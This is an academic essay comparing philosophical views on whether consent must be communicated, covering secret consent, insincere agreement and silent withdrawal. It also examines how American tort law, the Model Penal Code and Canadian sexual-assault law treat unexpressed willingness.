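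In one of Tadros's several objections to uptake, Bill asks Sally on Monday whether he can borrow her car on Wednesday. She emails her permission on Tuesday, but he doesn't read the email until Thursday. If consent requires uptake, Sally's consent seems to have come a day late. Dougherty finds a possible reply in Hallie Liberto's work on promises. Liberto considers someone who posts a promise and acts against it before the letter arrives. She thinks the writer has broken a promissory obligation if the letter is later received and understood, but not if the writer intercepts it. Dougherty says that a believer in uptake could treat consent the same way, so that when Bill reads the email on Thursday, he makes it true that he had permission on Wednesday. This position is consistent, but it means that if Bill took the car on Wednesday, whether he wronged Sally depends on whether he later deletes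 her email unread.

Tadros also objects that requiring uptake takes away some of the consenter's control. Dougherty agrees that a person might fail to consent despite her best efforts, but points out that no one would consent by accident. He suspects that this loss of control seldom matters in practice, because most people can make themselves understood with a little effort.

A further disagreement is about the value of permission that nobody uses. Tadros describes a woman who agrees to sex in a language that she wrongly thinks the man understands. He doesn't realise that she has agreed, and they don't have sex. Tadros thinks that she has consented, and that both of them have an interest in her having consented and not merely tried to. Dougherty asks why they should care whether sex that never took place would have been permissible, when they can instead value her having wanted it or having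 tried to tell him. His question also challenges the mental-state view. Renzo defends silent consent partly on the ground that people care whether others wrong them, but Dougherty argues that they may care more about being willing than about having changed anyone's duties.

### Letting someone else's choice guide one's conduct

Healey appeals to the value of shared understanding to argue against the view that people communicate consent only to inform others of it. He intends his publicity condition to protect shared understanding, but the condition is fairly weak. It doesn't require two people to reach an understanding, or even require one to read the other's message. An ordinary email can satisfy the condition before the recipient opens it, because the sender and recipient both know that he can open it. An encrypted email may not satisfy the condition if the sender has no idea whether the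 recipient has the key. Healey also leaves open whether futuristic brain scanners could make consent public without any communication.

So the condition only makes a shared understanding more likely, and a different rule might do this equally well. Suppose consent is an inner choice, but friends have a duty to ask before they borrow each other's things. If Dan and Carla both followed this rule and knew that they did, Dan could be confident that Carla would wait for his answer before taking his book. A defender of the mental-state view can therefore grant that friends who never ask or tell are missing something valuable. Healey would need a further argument to show that Dan still has a claim against Carla's taking the book after he silently decides to let her.

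Renzo agrees with the defenders that communication only informs the other person of the consent, but he also thinks the consenter's decision should guide that person's conduct. When the parent at the security camera waives a claim because the son is about to take the money anyway, the parent is adjusting to the son's behaviour, when it should be the other way round. Renzo therefore calls such consent *defective* and thinks the son still has reason to apologise.

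He finds the same pattern in other powers. A general sees that his enraged troops are about to charge without waiting for his command, so he orders the charge to save face. The order is binding, and a soldier who stayed behind would be liable to punishment, but the general has not led anyone. Forgiveness can also be defective, as when the wrongdoer has not repented. The victim then has no further claim against the wrongdoer, who still ought to admit what he did.

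Most defenders would say the son should apologise simply because he was culpable. Renzo therefore changes the example so that the son needs the money to prevent a tragedy and isn't to blame for taking it. He thinks the son still ought to apologise or compensate the parent, or at least explain himself. The son plausibly should explain himself, but a defender can say the same of anyone who takes things without a word. Compensation is harder to justify, because the parent had decided to let him have the money. Renzo's claim is also modest, since he holds that the parent has no *right* to any of this.

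Renzo uses two imaginary devices to argue that communicating consent only informs others of it. The first lights up when a person wants to do something, such as lend a friend her car. The friend would still have to wait, because she might decide against lending it. The second lights up only when she waives her claim to the car. Everyone is connected to it whether they like it or not, so the light isn't a message from her. Renzo can't see why a friend who is watching this light would be wrong to take the car before she says anything. He thinks people's only reason to care about announcing their decisions themselves is that they are usually the most reliable source.

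They may have another reason. If others can't act on a person's decision until she speaks, she can try it out first. She can decide at breakfast to lend her friend the car and remember at ten that she needs it, before anyone has acted on her decision. With the device, her friend might already have taken the car. Renzo answers that people can also change their minds just after they have spoken. That is true, but they choose when to speak. A defender of the mental-state view can accept this as a reason for the friend to wait until she offers, even when he already knows what she has decided.

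## Insincere agreement, silent withdrawal and the risk to the other person

In most of the cases so far, the neighbour had more freedom than he knew, but the mental-state view can also leave him with less than he thinks he has. If the owner's words are only evidence of an inner choice, he has no permission when she says yes without making that choice, and he loses permission he already had when she silently changes her mind. In either case, he may wrong her while doing exactly what she told him he could do.

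### An offer the owner did not mean

In *Permissive consent*, a motorcycle's owner insincerely offers her boss a ride on it, believing that it doesn't run. Manson finds it hard to see how the boss wrongs her by accepting an offer she made freely, but the mental-state view implies that the boss does wrong her.

A reviewer of Manson's paper suggested that the view can avoid this result. Perhaps the owner did consent, on condition that the motorcycle worked. She would then be like a man who bets on a racehorse because someone falsely assured him it would win. He has no complaint when it loses, because he took a gamble.

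Manson answers with a modified case in which the owner disabled the motorcycle herself so that she could safely make the offer. It would be odd for her to set aside her objection on condition that the motorcycle works, when her plan depends on it not working. Even the original case is awkward for the reviewer, whose account implies that she consents if the motorcycle works, although Manson stipulates that she would have refused if she had thought it did.

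Manson adds that the comparison with gambling supports his view. Someone who places a bet without meaning it still owes the money if he loses, and someone who bets only in his head has not placed a bet. But people who bet take on obligations to each other, and defenders of the mental-state view already accept that a promise must be communicated. They can say the same about bets without accepting that permission must be communicated too.

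A better reply is to grant that the boss did nothing wrong and explain why. Ferzan (2017), in *The Bluff*, argues that people can change their rights by pretending to. If one person culpably causes another to believe that she has consented, her insincere consent counts as consent. In the same way, someone who threatens an attack he doesn't intend to carry out loses his right against defensive force, just as a real attacker does. Renzo agrees that an owner who intentionally misleads someone into thinking he may take her car *forfeits* her claim that he leave it alone. With this addition, the mental-state view no longer implies that the boss wrongs the motorcycle's owner. (The law has its own category for some of these cases, apparent consent, which *Losing the Right to Assert You've Been Wronged* (2020) calls "not consent at all".)

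Forfeiture is a natural addition, because someone who deliberately deceives another person can hardly complain when he believes her. But Ferzan notes that the owner forfeits nothing if a third person tricks the boss into believing that she has agreed, since she misled nobody. Forfeiture also depends on culpability, so it doesn't obviously apply to an owner who misleads someone through an innocent mistake.

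### The surgeon's gamble

Bolinger thinks that making consent depend on an inner choice causes trouble even among honest people. To show what consent is for, she imagines a world without it. In that world, an operation doesn't violate a person's rights if he stably and autonomously desires it, and otherwise it does. (She doesn't claim that desire really has this power.)

Arnold asks Beth to perform an operation that he doesn't strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth would like to help, but she cares more about not violating anyone's rights. Arnold may be mistaken about what he wants and discover this partway through, or he may not be sincere. If she operates in either case, she will have done him a serious wrong and may also owe him compensation. She wrongs nobody by declining, so she may reasonably decline, which leaves Arnold without a surgeon.

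Consent is supposed to solve Arnold's problem by shifting the risk from Beth to him. Once he consents, she can operate without violating his rights, even if it turns out that he doesn't really want the operation. But if consent requires an inner choice, Arnold could sign a form and say that he understands the risks without having made that choice. Neither act would assure Beth that she has permission, so she would again risk violating his rights by operating.

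Bolinger calls Beth's position *normative opacity*, which means that she can't tell whether she has received permission. Under normative opacity, well-meaning people can be sure of avoiding blame for violating one another's rights, but they can't be sure of avoiding the violations themselves. When a violation does occur, someone has to bear the burden. This is an objection to every view on which consent requires a hidden state of mind, including views that require both a choice and an outward sign, and Manson's view, which requires a particular intention.

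Defenders of the mental-state view will say that Beth has little to fear, since nobody could blame her. Bolinger answers that an excuse neither lessens the wrong nor removes the duty to compensate for it. An excuse also can't replace consent in Beth's reasoning, because Arnold's consent is a reason for her to regard the operation as permissible, and the prospect of being excused is not. Someone who relied on excuses would be trying to avoid blame rather than to avoid wronging people.

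This answer is right about excuses, but Beth's risk of wronging Arnold is smaller than it seems. Much of the apparent risk that he hasn't consented comes from the possibility that he is wrong about his own desires. On the mental-state view, that mistake doesn't matter, because he has to decide to allow the operation, and he can do so even if he later finds that he never really wanted it. If he lies about having decided, forfeiture protects Beth. He might still say yes out of confusion or inattention, but she can reduce that risk by talking to him. Conscientious people accept small risks of wronging others whenever they drive, and Arnold's operation is a reason to accept this one. Some risk remains, though, and Bolinger can fairly ask why Beth should bear it when Arnold was the one who signed.

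### Two routes to permission

Bolinger's solution is to let the signature itself give permission. She compares it to promising, where a person who says "I promise" without meaning it is bound all the same. Her proposal leaves a blank for the correct account of sincere consent, which she calls the core analysis, and adds a second route:

- **Giving consent.** A person consents to an act if she either satisfies the core analysis or communicates that she has done so and doesn't cancel the communication.
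- **Receiving permission.** The other person receives permission just if she satisfies the core analysis, or she communicates that she consents, doesn't cancel this, and his best available evidence doesn't undermine it.

By the second route, a person can consent without intending to. What her behaviour communicates depends on how her community uses such signals, and neither her private intention nor his private interpretation settles it. To keep people from giving away their rights by accident, Bolinger sets two conditions for behaviour to count as consent. *Publicity* requires that most members of the community know the behaviour communicates consent to the act, and reasonably expect the others to know it. *Burdens* requires that every member can generally avoid the behaviour without undue burden.

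Suppose a woman tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow her car for the weekend. Everyone knows what such a remark means, and it is easy to avoid making. In Bolinger's view, she can't complain if he uses the car, even if she wasn't really thinking about what she said. Bolinger also applies this to Adele, a newcomer who wanders into an auction and raises her hand, unaware that she is placing a bid. Adele has consented unless the auctioneer can tell that she doesn't understand. Otherwise, Bolinger argues, one visitor's ignorance would make the signal unreliable for everybody. This proposal differs from forfeiture, since Adele has not culpably misled anyone.

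The conditions are stricter when more is at stake. A mistake about a car is easy to correct, so an informal remark is enough, but a signal of consent to surgery must be very easy to avoid giving. If a mistake would seriously harm the other person, the person acting must also look for better evidence when his is weak, though how much checking a given risk requires is a separate question. Burdens also rules out some signals that people rely on. If men in some society take a woman's "no" as an invitation to persuade her, her "no" still doesn't communicate consent, because otherwise she would have no safe and easy way to refuse.

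On this account, the motorcycle's owner gave permission because she could have kept quiet. But the result would change if refusing her boss would have had serious consequences for her. Bolinger holds that when someone has that kind of power over another person, and knows it, the other person's agreement may not communicate consent at all.

Bolinger's proposal does not extend to a case in which a consent form is mixed up. A nurse hands a doctor a form that appears to have the patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign it, but she neither signed it nor agrees to the operation. The doctor has excellent evidence of consent and is blameless if she operates, but she still wrongs the patient and owes her compensation. Bolinger sees no reason to make the patient bear the loss, because the patient did nothing to cause the mistake.

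That verdict seems correct, but it puts the doctor in the position Bolinger wanted to spare Beth. Even if Beth watches Arnold sign, she may not know that his brother has threatened him. If such a threat makes his consent invalid, she still can't be certain that she has permission. Bolinger sets most questions about validity aside, but a surgeon can't. Bolinger's proposal removes one source of uncertainty and leaves others, so it can't rest on the idea that people must always be able to tell whether they have permission. A better basis is the fairness claim that a person who freely gives a clear signal should bear the burden if it misleads someone.

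### What this leaves of secret consent

None of this shows that a silent choice can't give permission. Bolinger argues that inner assent isn't *necessary* for consent, but she explicitly leaves open whether it is *sufficient*. Anyone who holds the mental-state view can fill the blank in her proposal with that view. The owner who silently decides to lend her mower then gives permission by the first route, and the owner who insincerely offers her motorcycle gives it by the second.

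Her argument about risk also gives the neighbour little reason to object to secret consent. Beth may lack a permission she seems to have, whereas the neighbour has a permission he can't see. If he is conscientious, he leaves the mower alone and loses a morning's mowing. If he takes it, he doesn't violate the owner's right, because she has secretly chosen to permit it. Well-meaning people risk wronging someone when hidden facts remove permission, but not when hidden facts give it.

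Bystanders are worse off, because a passer-by who stops the neighbour at the shed may be interfering with something the owner allows and has no way of finding out. Bolinger thinks only observable behaviour changes how third parties should share out the burdens when something goes wrong, so even on the most generous reading a silent yes does less than a spoken one. Filling the blank with an inner choice raises a further difficulty. Either route is enough by itself, so a woman who inwardly allows a kiss while refusing it aloud would have given permission. Anyone who thinks a spoken refusal should settle the matter would have to add a rule to that effect.

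### The owner who changes her mind

A person can sincerely agree to something and then change her mind without telling the other person. On Friday the owner tells her neighbour he can use her mower in the morning. At breakfast on Saturday she decides she needs it herself. She means to tell him, but her sister rings and she forgets, so he takes the mower at ten.

On the mental-state view, the neighbour's permission ended at breakfast, so he wrongs the owner without being to blame. A view that requires both a choice and a sign gives the same result if the choice must last as long as the permission. On Manson's theory, the owner can withdraw consent only by doing something she intends her neighbour to recognise. On Bolinger's proposal, she communicated her consent and hasn't cancelled it. He therefore still has permission on these last two accounts. These verdicts are inferences from each theory's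 conditions, not statements by its defenders. Many owners would think it was up to them to say something, and would feel awkward accepting the neighbour's apology.

Renzo tries to spare the mental-state view the worst of these results by limiting the power to withdraw. Suppose the owner silently withdraws her permission and then waves her neighbour towards the shed so that she can call him a thief. Renzo holds that she has forfeited the power to withdraw. Otherwise she could turn people into wrongdoers by lying about her state of mind, and they would have no fair chance to avoid it. But the forgetful owner isn't misleading anyone on purpose. Renzo believes forfeiture covers at least some people who mislead others unintentionally, but doesn't work out which. If it covers her, silent withdrawal succeeds mainly when the silence isn't the person's fault.

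A medical case suggests that this would be a sensible conclusion. A patient agrees to a minor operation on her hand and is awake while the surgeon performs it, but a sedative has unexpectedly left her unable to speak or move. Halfway through, when the surgeon could safely stop, she decides that he must not go on. He notices nothing and finishes the operation. On the mental-state view, he wrongs her from the moment she decides, though again he is not to blame. On the other two accounts, he has her permission until the end, and it would be hard to tell her afterwards that she had permitted all of it.

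Bolinger's reasoning supports an exception for this patient. She holds people responsible for their signals because they can avoid sending them, and she thinks accidental consent to surgery is unlikely partly because a person can revoke it at any time. This patient signed willingly, but she can't revoke her consent. Her position also differs from that of someone who accepts a general anaesthetic knowing that she won't be able to change her mind. Under Bolinger's definition as it stands, though, the patient's consent still holds because she has not cancelled it.

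On the mental-state view, giving consent and withdrawing it are both choices, so consent doesn't come and go with each wish. A frightened patient may wish a dozen times in half an hour that the surgeon would stop, but if he decides to put up with it, he is still consenting, though reluctantly. So is a host who lets in a guest she hoped would decline. Bolinger thinks that if consent is to guide people, it must be fairly stable, as laws must be, and must not shift undetectably. The worry that silent withdrawal would make consent this unstable is exaggerated, because a change in wishes isn't enough to withdraw it.

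### Whether several things can do consent's work

Keiser thinks the dispute persists because both sides assume only one kind of thing can be consent. On her pluralist view, a signal removes the duty not to run an unjustified risk, and an inner attitude removes a separate duty not to act against the person's wishes. For simplicity, she takes that attitude to be a lack of opposition to the act.

Someone who relies on an insincere yes may therefore wrong the person who said it without taking an unjustified risk. Keiser rejects views that always require both a choice and a signal, because they conflate two separate reasons and require a signal even where there is hardly any risk. She also finds Bolinger's proposal too weak, since it can treat one element as enough when the other duty still applies. Keiser is not sure that behaviour ever gives permission without the inner attitude.

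The table compares four positions on whether the person who takes the mower or motorcycle wrongs its owner. It assumes that Keiser's two duties apply to property as they do to sex, her main example, and that the person who acts on a silent yes has no good reason to think he is allowed.

| The owner | Mental-state view | Mental-state view with forfeiture | Two routes, with an inner choice as the core | Pluralism |
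|---|---|---|---|---|
| silently decides to allow it | No | No | No | Yes, by running the risk |
| says yes insincerely | Yes | No | No | Yes, by acting against her wishes |
| changes her mind and forgets to say so | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes, by acting against her wishes |

The views in the last two columns both give weight to choices and to signals, yet they disagree in every row. A view that counts both therefore also has to say whether either alone is enough, as Bolinger's proposal allows, or whether each removes only its own duty, as Keiser thinks. The difference is substantive because it affects whether the boss owes the motorcycle's owner an apology.

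Keiser's argument doesn't settle that question. It relies on the premise that a person can wrong someone by acting when she lacks the right attitude, even if he has taken no unjustified risk. Keiser takes this to be uncontroversial about unwanted sex, where it is very plausible. But Bolinger denies it for cases where someone has freely given a clear signal that she could easily have avoided giving, and the case of the boss with the motorcycle is one of these. Keiser therefore assumes an answer to what the two of them dispute.

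In explaining how his own theory differs from a mere compromise, Renzo remarks that one can respond to almost any dispute between two views of something by distinguishing two types of it and combining them. He thinks this is of limited interest even when it works. Keiser does more than that, because she identifies two duties and explains how a person can be released from each. But Dougherty also treats the two wrongs as distinct and still holds that permission requires behaviour, so one can separate them without being a pluralist about consent.

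A defender of the mental-state view can accept both of Keiser's duties and reserve the word "consent" for what removes the duty not to act against someone's wishes. Keiser thinks this begs the question, but even if she is right, the silent owner's choice still removes that duty without any signal. The remaining dispute is whether the neighbour also owed it to the owner not to risk acting against her wishes.

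## How tort and criminal law treat willingness that was never expressed

Suppose the mower's owner sues her neighbour for taking it, and during the case he discovers that she had already decided to lend it to him. The court must decide whether he owes her anything. American tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongs such as trespass and battery (unlawful touching), applies the rule that Hurd, Alexander and Ferzan would choose.

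### Willingness as the rule in tort

Section 892 of the second Restatement of Torts, which Simons quotes, defines consent as "willingness in fact for conduct to occur" and adds that it "need not be communicated to the actor". The Restatements set out the common law and are written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts don't have to follow them, but they often do.

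In the section's illustration, a man tells one neighbour that he is glad for all his neighbours to use his swimming pool. Another neighbour, who doesn't know this, swims in it. If the owner sues for trespass, a court may find that he had consented and that the swimmer isn't liable.

The pool's owner did tell somebody, so this result might be compatible with an expression view that requires only some outward sign. An illustration to section 49 is harder to reconcile with such a view. A patient agrees to an operation on his nose. He also wants his tonsils out but forgets to mention it, and the doctor removes them while the patient is under anaesthetic. According to the Restatement, the patient's willingness counts as consent and the doctor isn't liable.

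Simons accepts the general rule but finds this example troubling, because doctors who could rely on silent willingness would have less incentive to obtain proper consent. The effect may be small, since a doctor can't count on his patient having secretly wanted the extra operation. But a doctor who is fairly sure of his patient's wishes might well skip an awkward conversation. Even if the patient did consent, his consent may also not be informed enough to be valid, because a patient who has never discussed a tonsillectomy with his doctor has probably not heard about its risks.

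The rule was once narrower. In *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Torts*, Russell compared an early version with Kentucky decisions. That version required a person to give her assent "to the person invading the interest". The pool's owner spoke to someone else and the patient spoke to nobody, so neither would have met this condition.

The third Restatement keeps the broader rule. A comment on section 13 is headed "Actual consent does not require communication of willingness to the actor", according to the contents list on the American Law Institute's website. Members approved that section in 2019, and the volume came out in April 2026 (American Law Institute, *Intentional Torts to Persons Is Now Available*, 2026).

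### Actual and apparent consent

The third Restatement differs from earlier ones mainly in how it sorts cases. Section 12, in the 2019 draft in The ALI Adviser's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, lists four categories, each of which is enough to prevent liability: actual consent, apparent consent, presumed consent (which covers some guesses about what a person would have agreed to) and emergencies. Actual consent is willingness. Apparent consent exists when the actor reasonably believes, perhaps wrongly, that the other person is willing.

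Simons illustrates apparent consent with a case based on *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.*, an 1891 Massachusetts decision. Passengers leaving a ship learn that they must be vaccinated to enter the United States. One of them tells a friend that she is unwilling, but she stands in the queue and holds out her arm. The nurse who vaccinates her is not liable.

In Simons's view, the nurse acted reasonably but still wronged the passenger. He compares her to someone who defends himself because he reasonably mistakes something for a knife attack. He calls apparent consent "a mens rea doctrine in actus reus clothing" because it concerns whether the defendant was at fault, though it looks like a rule about what the plaintiff did. To distinguish actual from apparent consent, he imagines giving the plaintiff a truth serum and asking whether she was willing at the time. If she says yes, she actually consented.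 If she says no, but a reasonable person would have thought she was willing, the defendant can rely only on apparent consent.

This division closely matches the distinction between wronging and culpability. It also gives Beth, Bolinger's surgeon, some of what she wanted. If Arnold signs the form without meaning it, she can rely on his signature, and he can't successfully sue her for battery. But she still can't be sure that she isn't wronging him.

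The defendant's belief doesn't always have to come from something the plaintiff did. In another of Simons's examples, Dana arrives at a dark, crowded party and mistakes Vera, a stranger, for her wife, who has a very similar green dress. Dana hugs Vera, who is offended. Most courts that have considered the point would excuse Dana if her mistake was reasonable. Geisinger (2021) notes in *Does Saying "Yes" Always Make It Right?* that a minority require an affirmative act by the plaintiff.

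Simons prefers the majority rule. He argues that if people were liable for every reasonable mistake, they would spend too much effort checking or avoid worthwhile activities. He adds that someone who objects to a common kind of contact can often say so beforehand. That is a fair point about a man who dislikes shaking hands, but it doesn't apply to Vera because she had no chance to object.

### Culpable but not liable

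A defendant who had no reason to think that the plaintiff was willing can't rely on apparent consent. If the plaintiff was in fact willing, a court has to choose between holding the defendant liable because he was culpable and finding him not liable because he violated no right.

In the first case, Harry, an escape artist, announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach as hard as they can at a certain time and place. Penn, an envious magician who hasn't heard the announcement, comes across Harry then and punches him. Harry has already braced himself for a blow. In the second, Bob tells his best friend at a party that he very much wants to kiss Aya but has been afraid to make the first move. He doesn't know she is there. On a dare, Aya walks up and kisses him before he can react.

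Simons holds that neither Penn nor Aya is liable for battery, but he considers both culpable and thinks both might be guilty of a criminal attempt. His verdicts match those of the mental-state view.

Neither example is a perfect test of secret consent. Harry chose to let anyone punch him, but he announced his choice in public, so Penn is in much the same position as Manson's friend who takes the motorbike without seeing the note. Bob's willingness is closer to being secret, but he said only that he would like to kiss Aya, and she gave him no time to decide whether to allow it. If consent is a decision, as Simons prefers to say, Bob may not have consented, because he may have had only a standing willingness. The patient who forgot to mention his tonsils is a better test, since forgetting to mention them suggests that he had already made up his mind.

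A further example limits the rule. A man at a costume party touches a masked woman sexually, believing she is a stranger. She is his girlfriend, and she recognises him and doesn't object. When she later learns what he believed, she is extremely upset. Simons thinks she could quite possibly recover damages, because when she accepted the touching she was fundamentally mistaken about what he was doing.

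That seems right, but it creates a difficulty for the rule. The owner of the mower might say that she decided to lend it to a neighbour, not to a man who was ready to steal from her. If such mistakes invalidate consent, many people who secretly consent have not consented validly, because they would object if they knew how little the other person cared about their permission. A defender of the rule can reduce this problem by counting a mistake only if the person would have decided differently had she known the truth. The owner might still have lent the mower to a thoughtless neighbour, whereas the girlfriend presumably would not have accepted the touching.

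### The missing cases

No decided case on wholly uncommunicated consent has come to light. Simons reported that he knew of none in which a court discussed the claim that consent need not be communicated to be effective. Geisinger names two Nebraska Supreme Court decisions that cite section 892, *Reavis v. Slominski* (1996) and *Wulf v. Kunnath* (2013), but a court can cite the rule without applying it against a plaintiff who kept her willingness to herself. Geisinger also describes a continuing debate over whether willingness is purely subjective or requires some communication.

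According to the abstract on LexBlog (2026), Simons's 2026 paper *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* still defines actual consent as willingness and draws many of its scenarios from the third Restatement. Simons now wants courts to abandon "constructive" consent entirely. Courts have occasionally used that label to deny damages even to people who openly objected and were plainly unwilling.

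The lack of cases isn't surprising. People who were happy about what happened rarely sue, and someone who does sue will usually say that she was unwilling. The defendant would then need evidence to contradict her, such as a diary or a friend she had told. How hard this is depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Geisinger reports that English courts usually make the plaintiff prove that she did not consent, while Canadian courts make the defendant prove that she did. American courts are divided, and the third Restatement takes no position. Under the Canadian rule, the neighbour would have to prove a decision he didn't know about when he took the mower.

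### Agreement and refusal in criminal cases

In two American criminal cases, what someone expressed differed from what they had inwardly chosen. In *People v. Burnham*, a husband had threatened his wife, and she expressed agreement to sexual acts that she did not inwardly accept. In *New York v. Bink*, the complainant expressed a refusal but had inwardly chosen to cooperate.

*Burnham* is weak evidence for the mental-state view, even though it may seem to show that words alone don't amount to consent. Someone who thinks that words are enough can say that the threats made the woman's agreement invalid, as with the hand offered under threat. Her apparent agreement matters more to the culpability of anyone who relied on it without knowing about the threats.

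The views differ more clearly on *Bink*. If a refusal means there was no consent, a man who ignores it commits the completed offence. On the mental-state view, he commits at most an attempt, because the other person had chosen to allow the act. Ferzan argues that such defendants can be punished under the law of attempt, so legislators need not make expression part of the definition of consent. But where the law punishes attempts less severely than completed crimes, the choice of definition can affect the sentence.

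### The Model Penal Code

The American Law Institute also publishes the Model Penal Code, a set of criminal provisions that legislatures can adopt. Ferzan describes a 2015 draft of the Code's new sexual offences that made sex despite a refusal a felony and sex without a "yes" in words or conduct a misdemeanour. In 2016 the institute moved away from communicated agreement and defined consent as willingness, a definition it has kept since. Willingness may be express, or a court may infer it from behaviour, including inaction.

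This is close to the mental-state view, except that a clear verbal refusal establishes that the person does not consent, whatever she privately thinks. The rule will appeal to anyone who believes that a woman can forbid a kiss by saying no even if she is inwardly willing. It also suits the criminal law, because a person who hears a refusal knows that he must stop.

The drafters also considered people who arrange in advance to ignore each other's protests. Simons describes a 2017 draft that gave a defence to someone who had ignored expressions of unwillingness, but only if the other person had explicitly permitted this beforehand and could withdraw the permission with an agreed word or gesture. A private wish that the partner ignore a refusal would not be enough.

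Not all American legislatures define consent as willingness. Ferzan quotes a Vermont statute from 2005 that defines it as "words or actions" indicating voluntary agreement. On a literal reading, a person who was willing but gave no sign of it had not consented. Ferzan also notes that over 800 colleges and universities had adopted affirmative consent rules by the time she wrote.

### Canada's two meanings of consent

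In *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada used one test for whether the complainant consented and another for whether the accused could rely on a mistaken belief that she did. Ewanchuk had interviewed a seventeen-year-old woman for a job and then touched her sexually in his trailer. He stopped each time she said no, but then started again. She testified that she was afraid and tried not to show it. The trial judge believed she had not wanted the touching but acquitted Ewanchuk on the ground of "implied consent". The Supreme Court convicted him and held that Canadian law has no such defence to sexual assault.

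In deciding whether the complainant had consented to the act, the court looked only to her state of mind. If she did not want the touching when it happened, she did not consent, however she appeared to others. Her behaviour is evidence of whether she is telling the truth about this. But an accused man who says he mistakenly believed she consented must have believed that she had *communicated* her agreement through words or conduct, not just that she was privately willing.

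The table compares these rules with the third Restatement's rules on battery. The entries follow from the general rules, not from decisions on these exact facts.

| The person touched | Battery, third Restatement | Sexual assault, Canada |
|---|---|---|
| is willing but has given no sign of it | Not liable | No completed offence |
| is unwilling but freely says yes | Not liable if the actor reasonably believed the yes | Mistaken belief can be a defence |
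| is unwilling and has given no sign either way, but the actor reasonably believes otherwise | Not liable in most courts | Mistaken belief is no defence |

The two systems agree about secret consent but differ over apparent consent. In most American courts, Dana could rely on Vera's apparent consent even though Vera had communicated nothing. A Canadian defendant who claims a mistaken belief in consent to a sexual act must have believed that the other person said or did something to agree.

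Under the Canadian rules, Dougherty's shy man, Sid, does not commit the completed offence, because he correctly believes that Sara is willing, though she has not communicated it. Another man with the same belief and evidence would commit it if his partner were unwilling. The mental-state view likewise implies that only the second man wrongs his partner. But the Canadian rule is stricter about blame, because the second man has no excuse even if his belief was reasonable. A legal system can therefore treat consent as a state of mind and still give people a strong reason to wait for an answer.

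### From the legal rule to the moral question

Ferzan counts tort law's agreement with her view as a point in the view's favour, and thinks criminal law reformers should take notice. But the agreement may show little about morality. *The Role of Tort Theory in the Third Restatement of Torts* (Simons 2024) explicitly distinguishes legal rules from moral ones. Judges have to consider whether a rule is public, clear and consistently applied, and whether the state may properly enforce it. For example, a person may have a moral duty to rescue a stranger when he can do so with little effort or risk, but the common law imposes no such duty.

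History also shapes the rules. Simons points out that someone who throws a stone past a person's head is not liable for assault if that person doesn't notice it at the time. But a man who gropes a sleeping subway passenger is liable for battery, even if she learns of it only from a friend. Simons doubts that courts starting afresh would choose this combination of rules. It would be unwise to infer from the assault rule that an unnoticed threat wrongs nobody, and the rule about unexpressed willingness may be no better a guide to morality.

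People can support section 892 as a good legal rule without accepting the mental-state view. Someone who thinks that consent requires expression might say that the neighbour wronged the mower's owner but that a court has no good reason to award her damages, since he did only what she had decided to let him do. Dougherty similarly suggests that criminal law could ignore Sid's wrong. Section 892 counts somewhat against this reading because it classes the owner's willingness as consent, not as a reason to deny her damages. But its drafters may have cared more about the result than about the theory behind it.

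The same caution applies to laws that require consent to be expressed. Ferzan gives the example of a law that forbids sex with anyone under sixteen. Legislators use age as a proxy for the capacity to consent, although they know that people don't all develop that capacity at the same age. They might likewise require a spoken yes because it is easier to prove than a state of mind, or because it protects people from those who misjudge whether they are willing. So someone who thinks consent is a state of mind could consistently vote for Vermont's definition.

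Criminal and civil law also have different purposes. A scope note to the third Restatement's chapter on consent, on The ALI Adviser, explains that the institute doesn't expect the Restatement and the Model Penal Code to define consent identically. The Restatement organises existing rules of liability, while the Model Penal Code proposes rules for punishment. The note suggests that because punishment can be so severe, there may be more reason for caution in criminal law before treating an encounter as non-consensual.

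The legal authorities also provide little independent support for one another. Simons, who was the chief reporter for the third Restatement's volume on intentional torts, includes himself in a list of scholars who favour a mental account of consent. Courts often copy earlier authorities. Geisinger traces a statement in an Idaho case that lack of consent is a "critical element" of battery to an earlier Idaho case, and from there to a textbook. Neither court had to decide whether the statement was true. Section 892 could spread in the same way. Each new citation would add to its authority, even though no judge had yet faced a plaintiff who was willing and told nobody.

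## When may one act on a guess about another's mind?

A court can ask afterwards what the mower's owner had decided. Her neighbour has to act before he knows, and if she is out he may have only a guess to go on. She has never minded lending tools, she likes him, and his lawn is plainly half cut. From this he might infer any of three things:

- She has chosen to let him use the mower.
- She would agree if he asked.
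- She would be glad afterwards that he had used it.

If consent is a mental act, the owner has consented only if she has made the choice. Standing willingness and later gladness permit nothing.

A person who would agree if asked may object to someone who doesn't ask. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, mentions a colleague who would gladly lend a book on request but would resent anyone who took it without asking. Approval after the fact is an even worse guide to whether one may act. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion because he is afraid of needles may be delighted, once he recovers, that the doctors ignored him, but they still acted without his consent because he had told them no.

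On the mental-state view, an inference never creates permission, however good it is, and affects only how far the neighbour is to blame. According to *Summary of 'The Epistemology of Consent' by Alexander Guerrero* (2019), Guerrero defends the principle that someone who justifiably believes another person consents is not culpable for acting on that belief, even if it is false and the act is objectively wrong. So a neighbour who makes a careful but mistaken guess still wrongs the owner.

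If he believes only that she *would* agree, he can't plead a mistake about consent, because he doesn't think she has given any. He needs some other justification.

### "She would have said yes"

Hospitals give blood to unconscious patients who haven't agreed to it, and the usual explanation is that the patient would have agreed. Enoch takes two objections seriously. One is that a power has no effect until someone uses it, just as a runner who would have won doesn't get the medal. The other is that the patient would have agreed for reasons, such as wanting to go on living, and those reasons seem to justify the transfusion by themselves.

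Enoch responds to the objection about reasons by pointing out that the doctor needn't know the patient's reasons. She might agree because she fears death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in every such case, the best explanation is that she would agree, since that is what the cases have in common.

To answer the objection about unused powers, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He finds two concerns: *nonalienation*, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which is having the last say. When Enoch's daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but the decision is his to make.

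Suppose two unconscious patients would both refuse blood if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist, and the other has a fear of needles he would like to lose. Enoch thinks giving blood to the Christian Scientist is more troubling, because it goes against something central to who she is. What people would have said can therefore matter to nonalienation, but it can't satisfy sovereignty, because they haven't actually made the decision.

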